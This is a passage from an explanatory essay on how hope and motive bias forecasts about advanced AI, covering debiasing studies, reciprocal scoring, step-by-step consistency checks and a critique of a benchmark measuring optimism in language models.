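| AI of this kind arrives | 20% | 60% |
| It arrives and causes extinction | 1% | 3% |
| It arrives and ends disease | 10% | 30% |

The hoped-for and feared outcomes are both now three times as likely as before, and the hoped-for one is still ten times as likely as the feared one. The forecasters' errors are therefore not evidence for either optimism or pessimism. Researchers answering AI Impacts' question about long-run impact had to assume that the machines would exist, so learning that the machines are more likely to exist gives them no direct reason to change their answers.

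There may be an indirect link. If advanced AI comes sooner, people will have less time to make it safe, and Ruth might raise her 5% for that reason. She might also think that faster AI would help safety researchers work faster. To decide between these views, she has to consider how AI systems fail and how quickly people can correct them, which results from a mathematical olympiad don't show.

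## How can such a judgement be checked and corrected?

Ruth can't wait until 2150 to see whether her probability was good, so any check has to examine how she reached it. Paying people for accuracy did little in most of the experiments, and Ecken and colleagues' statistical correction needs a panel whose members want different things. Other remedies each target a particular error, so reminding Ruth of other possible futures won't help if she has already thought of them all and prefers one.

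### Explaining a different outcome

People who explain how something might happen come to think it more likely, so an obvious remedy is to have them also explain how the opposite might happen. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether the second explanation has to be for the opposite outcome. They gave 307 students the records of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including their answers to a test of willingness to take risks. Each had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the records showed no link between taking risks and doing well.

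Each student explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might make no difference. Some then had to explain one of the other two possibilities. Everyone then rated the relationship between risk-taking and being a good firefighter from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship.

| What students explained | Average rating |
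| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| Only why risk-takers do worse | 5.87 |
| Only why risk-takers do better | 10.12 |
| Any two of the three possibilities | 8.24 to 8.93 |

Explaining a second outcome removed the effect of explaining the first, even when the two weren't opposites. Students who had explained "better" and "no difference" gave much the same ratings as those who had explained "worse" and "no difference", so they were not just averaging their two explanations. Their written reasons also often mentioned possibilities they hadn't explained. Hirt and Markman think that finding a second explanation makes people realise the outcome is hard to predict, so they start to imagine other outcomes.

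In a second experiment, with 548 students, explaining a big win for a school football team made students favour that team. If they then explained a narrow win for the *same* team, they favoured it much less, although they still remembered more facts in its favour. A third experiment found that explaining an alternative works better when people find the alternative plausible. Ruth should therefore explain how medicine could keep improving while people still fall ill. Imagining that a meteorite destroys every hospital would probably help her less.

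The experiment shows how to undo the effect of an explanation, but it doesn't show how to undo the effect of a wish, because the students had no reason to hope for any particular answer about firefighters. The second explanation also brought their ratings back to about 8.24, where they would have been without explaining anything, rather than to the 7 that the records implied. The students may have had good reasons of their own for thinking that firefighters need to take risks. But if Ruth's starting point is already too hopeful, explaining two outcomes may only return her to it.

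People also have to use the technique without being made to. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) thought that advice to consider the alternatives had little effect in practice. Training may work better. Sellier et al. (2019) found that people who had played a training game made better decisions in a later case exercise, apparently because they focused less on finding evidence for their first idea. The game gave players practice and personal feedback on their biases. Ruth could get such feedback on practice problems, but not on her forecast for 2150.

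### Listing the alternatives first

In three studies, one of them with medical professionals, *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* found that people overlooked other causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect to its cause. Ruth could imagine that disease has ended by 2150 and ask what probably ended it, and she might then think of causes besides gene editing. But Koehler thought that assuming an outcome was enough to make people more confident in it, so the question may also make her more confident that disease will end.

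She could instead give every possible outcome a probability before she judges her favourite, but this usually made people more overconfident in ten experiments by Hu and Simmons (2023). Participants predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, and some of them first divided their probability among all the possible outcomes. Hu and Simmons had expected this to reduce overconfidence, as earlier research suggested, but it may have reinforced what people already believed. The experiments, first presented in *Does Providing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2021), were preregistered and involved 11,157 people, so the evidence is substantial.

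Hirt and Markman's students had to work out how a second possibility could be true, whereas someone can write "15%" next to an outcome without thinking about it. This difference may explain why the two remedies had such different results. A list of rival outcomes may therefore help Ruth only if she tries to explain each one. The rivals also need to be plausible, because in some other experiments adding implausible alternatives made the favoured outcome seem stronger by comparison, although not when people answered in numbers.

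### Separate judges and different scales

An organisation could ask one group of people how good each future would be and another group how likely it is. This works best for preventing people from overstating a risk out of caution. An engineer might report a 5% chance of dam failure as 8% because the failure would be terrible, but she has less reason to do so if she knows that her colleagues will take the harm into account.

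Having different people judge probability and value could help more with dull intermediate questions than with extreme outcomes. Anyone estimating the probability that disease will end already knows that this would be good, so separating the judgements can't remove her hope. But a statistician can estimate how many new drugs will pass their trials in the 2030s without knowing that someone will use her answer in a forecast of utopia. To test whether knowing this changes the estimates, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the statisticians what the estimate is for and compare the two groups' answers.

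Asking for a probability on more than one scale shows how settled the judgement is, but doesn't correct it. Averaging the answers doesn't correct it either, because the result depends on which average is used. The public's two median estimates for extinction, 5% and about 1 in 15 million, have an ordinary average of 2.5%, but their geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any size, is about 1 in 17,000.

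### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Nobody can pay Ruth for an accurate forecast of 2150, because the answer will come too late. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good records into two teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast, which can be checked at once. If Ruth expects the other team to forecast as accurately as it can, her best strategy is to do the same.

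They tested the idea in June 2021 with questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They promised $100 to the five people in one group whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes, and $100 to the five in another group whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, they awarded the prizes at random. The table gives the median error of each group in standard deviations, measured from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

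| Reward for | People | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching what happened | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (random prizes) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the superforecasters' answers worked as well as predicting events on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. But the superforecasters who took the survey were themselves competing for a prize for matching what happened, and everyone knew that the outcomes would be known within four weeks. Both groups therefore had a reason to look for the truth, whereas a panel on human extinction would have no such date by which its answers could be checked.

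Karger and colleagues assume in their model that each forecaster's information is unbiased. The method works less well if forecasters share a hope. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is *t* and she expects the other team's median to be *m*. If she cares about the truth with strength α and about the prize with strength π, she will choose the forecast *f* that minimises

α(f − t)² + π(f − m)²

which is

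f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

A forecaster may think utopia has a 10% chance but expect her hopeful colleagues to say 20%. If she cares four times as much about the prize for matching their forecasts as about the truth, she will report (10 + 4 × 20)/5, or 18%. A larger prize would push her closer to 20%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records shouldn't expect one another to be biased. However, those records come from short-term questions, and according to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 such questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

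The best answer also depends on which panel someone is paid to match. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts put the chance of extinction at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for existential risks anyway, while conceding that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They would combine it with questions about early signs that people can check within a few years. To choose a useful sign A of a distant outcome X, they compare how far A would move the average forecast with how much forecasters would still disagree:

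evidence ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In their invented example, economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 has a 45% chance if AI passes a demanding programming test by 2030 and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If forecasts in both cases have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio is about 3.5. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series would leave the chance of such growth at 15% either way, so its ratio is zero.

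Such signs offer a check on hope, because forecasters can say how much each result would move them before they know whether the news is good. If the programming test is as likely to succeed as to fail, then a forecaster's probability of rapid growth today should be

0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 10% = 27.5%

If she says 27.5% today and would raise it to 45% after good news but leave it unchanged after bad news, she is inconsistent. Tappin and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry in voters' reactions to polls. She can discover it in her own judgement before either result arrives.

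### A 20% chance of a radically good future

Suppose Ivo gives a 20% chance that AI will have ended most disease and poverty by 2050. To check this estimate, he first splits the outcome into steps and estimates the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before |
| --- | --- |
| AI can do most research as well as people | 60% |
| People keep control of it | 70% |
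| It finds ways to end most disease and poverty | 60% |
| These reach nearly everyone by 2050 | 50% |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 12.6%. If every step is necessary, Ivo can't keep both this answer and his 20%. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, though, because he may have left out another route. If weaker AI would still have a 10% chance of ending disease and poverty, that adds 0.4 × 10%, or 4 percentage points, for a total of 16.6%.

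He may also have forgotten to assume the earlier steps when he judged a later one. Perhaps he said 50% for the last step because governments today are slow to distribute medicines. In a world that already has such capable AI, he might think 80% is more reasonable, and the product would then be 20% after all.

The number of steps can itself make the estimate too low. Suppose an outcome needs ten steps, each with a true conditional probability of 95%, so its true probability is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the pull towards an even split (with *w* = 0.2) lowers each judgement to 86%, the product is only 22%. With improbable steps, the same pull makes the estimate too high. Three steps that each have a 5% chance would each be judged to have a 14% chance, and the product would be about 22 times the true probability.

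Ivo next lists the rival outcomes. He gives 20% to the radically good future, 40% to a clearly better world, 30% to one much like today's, 15% to a clearly worse one and 5% to catastrophe. These add up to 110%, so at least one is too high. Reducing them all in proportion would turn his 20% into about 18%, but the error might lie entirely in one of the others. A total of 100% would have been only slight reassurance, since anyone can adjust five numbers to reach it.

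A few weeks later, a colleague asks him to fill in "a 1-in-X chance". She waits because, if she asked straight away, he would probably convert 20% into 1 in 5. An answer of 1 in 6, or 17%, is close enough to 20%. An answer of 1 in 500, or 0.2%, would mean he has no settled estimate, and anyone who uses his number should try the calculation with both 20% and 0.2%.

Finally, Ivo asks whether he would have reached 20% on the same evidence if the outcome had been equally extreme but bad. He doesn't have to give catastrophe the same probability as utopia, because the evidence about them differs. But wherever the two forecasts rely on the same claim, he must use the same number. Capable AI has a 60% chance in both, and if people have a 70% chance of keeping control of it, they have a 30% chance of losing it. If losing control would lead to catastrophe 40% of the time, this route to catastrophe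 has a probability of

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 7.2%

This is more than the 5% in his list, so he has found another inconsistency. He should also compare his standards of evidence. If he accepted "AI will find a way" for the third step towards utopia, he can't reject a path to catastrophe just because nobody has described every detail of it.

| What Ivo finds | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The steps give 12.6%, while he said 20% | A step is too low, a route is missing or 20% is too high |
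| The rival outcomes add up to 110% | At least one is too high, though perhaps not his favourite |
| 20% becomes 1 in 6 | Nothing worth correcting |
| 20% becomes 1 in 500 | He has no settled estimate |
| Utopia gets 20% and catastrophe 7.2% | Nothing by itself |
| Capable AI gets 60% when he thinks about utopia and 25% when he thinks about catastrophe | What he is imagining has probably influenced his judgement |

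Ivo could also pass every check and still be wrong. If hope has raised his probability that people will keep control of AI from 40% to 70%, and he consistently uses 70% for that outcome and 30% for the alternative, none of these comparisons will reveal the error.

### Are language models neutral judges?

A language model has no sick father and no career to protect, so it might seem a good source of a second opinion. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in 16 models from eight developers. They wrote 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothes shop considering online sales. In separate requests, they asked each model for the probability of the good outcome (the student passes) and of the bad one (the student doesn't pass). The two should add up to 100%. Their score is

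score = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

A positive score counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative ones. When a scenario stated the chance, every model repeated it.

But the score doesn't measure optimism. Removing the brackets gives

score = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

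and swapping the two probabilities leaves this unchanged. A model that gives passing 70% and failing 50% scores 20, and so does one that gives passing 50% and failing 70%. Cho and Koshiyama's own example of a pessimistic response gave passing 72% and failing only 20%. The score shows whether a model's two answers add up to too much or too little. To see how they vary with valence, we have to look at them separately, which the averages for six models make possible.

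| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Four of the six models gave bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones. The gap was 6.6 points for Haiku, larger than for Sonnet, although their scores labelled Haiku an "optimist" and Sonnet a "pessimist". Even these gaps don't establish a bias, because the scenarios have no known true probabilities. The bad outcome was also often the good one with "not" added, so the gaps may come from that word rather than from the outcome's value.

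Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. The model's average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, and they concluded that the warning had removed only about a third of the bias. However, they compared the change in an average estimate with a score that adds two estimates. If the warning lowered both estimates by 3.5 points, the score would have fallen by 7 of its original 10 points. In that case, the model would have given lower numbers for bad outcomes as well as good ones.

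The benchmark does show that models contradict themselves, and that their developers' choices affect how they do so. Cho and Koshiyama compared versions of the same model before and after the training that turns it into a chat assistant. After that training, the score rose by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models. The answer a model gives when asked for a neutral probability therefore depends partly on which company trained it.

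It isn't clear that AI models forecast well enough to correct anyone's probability judgements. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 correctly chose the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen, it was right 49% of the time, and the best models were right 53% of the time. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may be out of date.

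The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by an average of 9.5 months. Some of this error may come from the test itself, because the researchers could only ask about advances that had already happened. For example, an expert might correctly think that each of many discoveries is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, and so predict "in five years" for each. If researchers check only the discoveries that came within two years, her predictions will seem about four years too late on average.

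Wu and colleagues did not compare welcome advances with unwelcome ones, so their results don't show whether an outcome's desirability affects models' estimates. Models may also just repeat our estimates, as Kauk's 10% suggests. They could still help find inconsistencies. Ivo can't forget that he has just said 20%, but he can ask a model about each step and each rival outcome in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. He can put the good and bad versions in random order and check whether the answers are consistent.

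### What a motive proves

If Ivo's 20% passes all these checks, a critic may still point out that he owns shares in an AI company. That gives him a motive to be hopeful, but whether AI ends disease doesn't depend on what he owns. A forecaster with a strong motive can still be right because the evidence supports what he wants.

The motive does affect how much a reader can learn from the forecast alone. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end disease, and then hears a disinterested expert announce that it will. If such an expert would say this 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the announcement is three times as likely in the first case, and Ruth's probability should rise to 25%. If the head of an AI company would say it 90% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it is false, his announcement should raise her probability from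 10% to only about 10.5%.

Learning about the motive therefore moves Ruth's estimate back towards 10%, much as shrinking an estimate moves it towards a prior. She would have reason to go below 10% only if the company head said less than she expected. For example, if people in his position usually promise a cure for everything and he promises only better painkillers, she would have reason to lower her estimate below 10%.

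How much Ruth should lower an estimate such as Ivo's 20% depends on how strongly hope affects him. Removing the average effect found in the experiments on contests would leave 16% if hope adds percentage points, or just under 18% if it multiplies the odds. If his hopes multiplied the odds by five, the corrected figure would be under 5%. Ruth can't tell from the small-stakes experiments which correction suits somebody who has staked his savings and career on AI.

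Ruth also has to apply the same standard to his critics. A professor who has spent twenty years arguing that AI is overrated has a motive to say 1%. If she discounts only the forecasters who disagree with her, her own hopes or fears will determine her answer.

Ruth can still examine Ivo's arguments, but his hopes may have influenced which evidence he mentions. If he cites five drugs that AI helped to discover and all five work, she should find out how many others failed.
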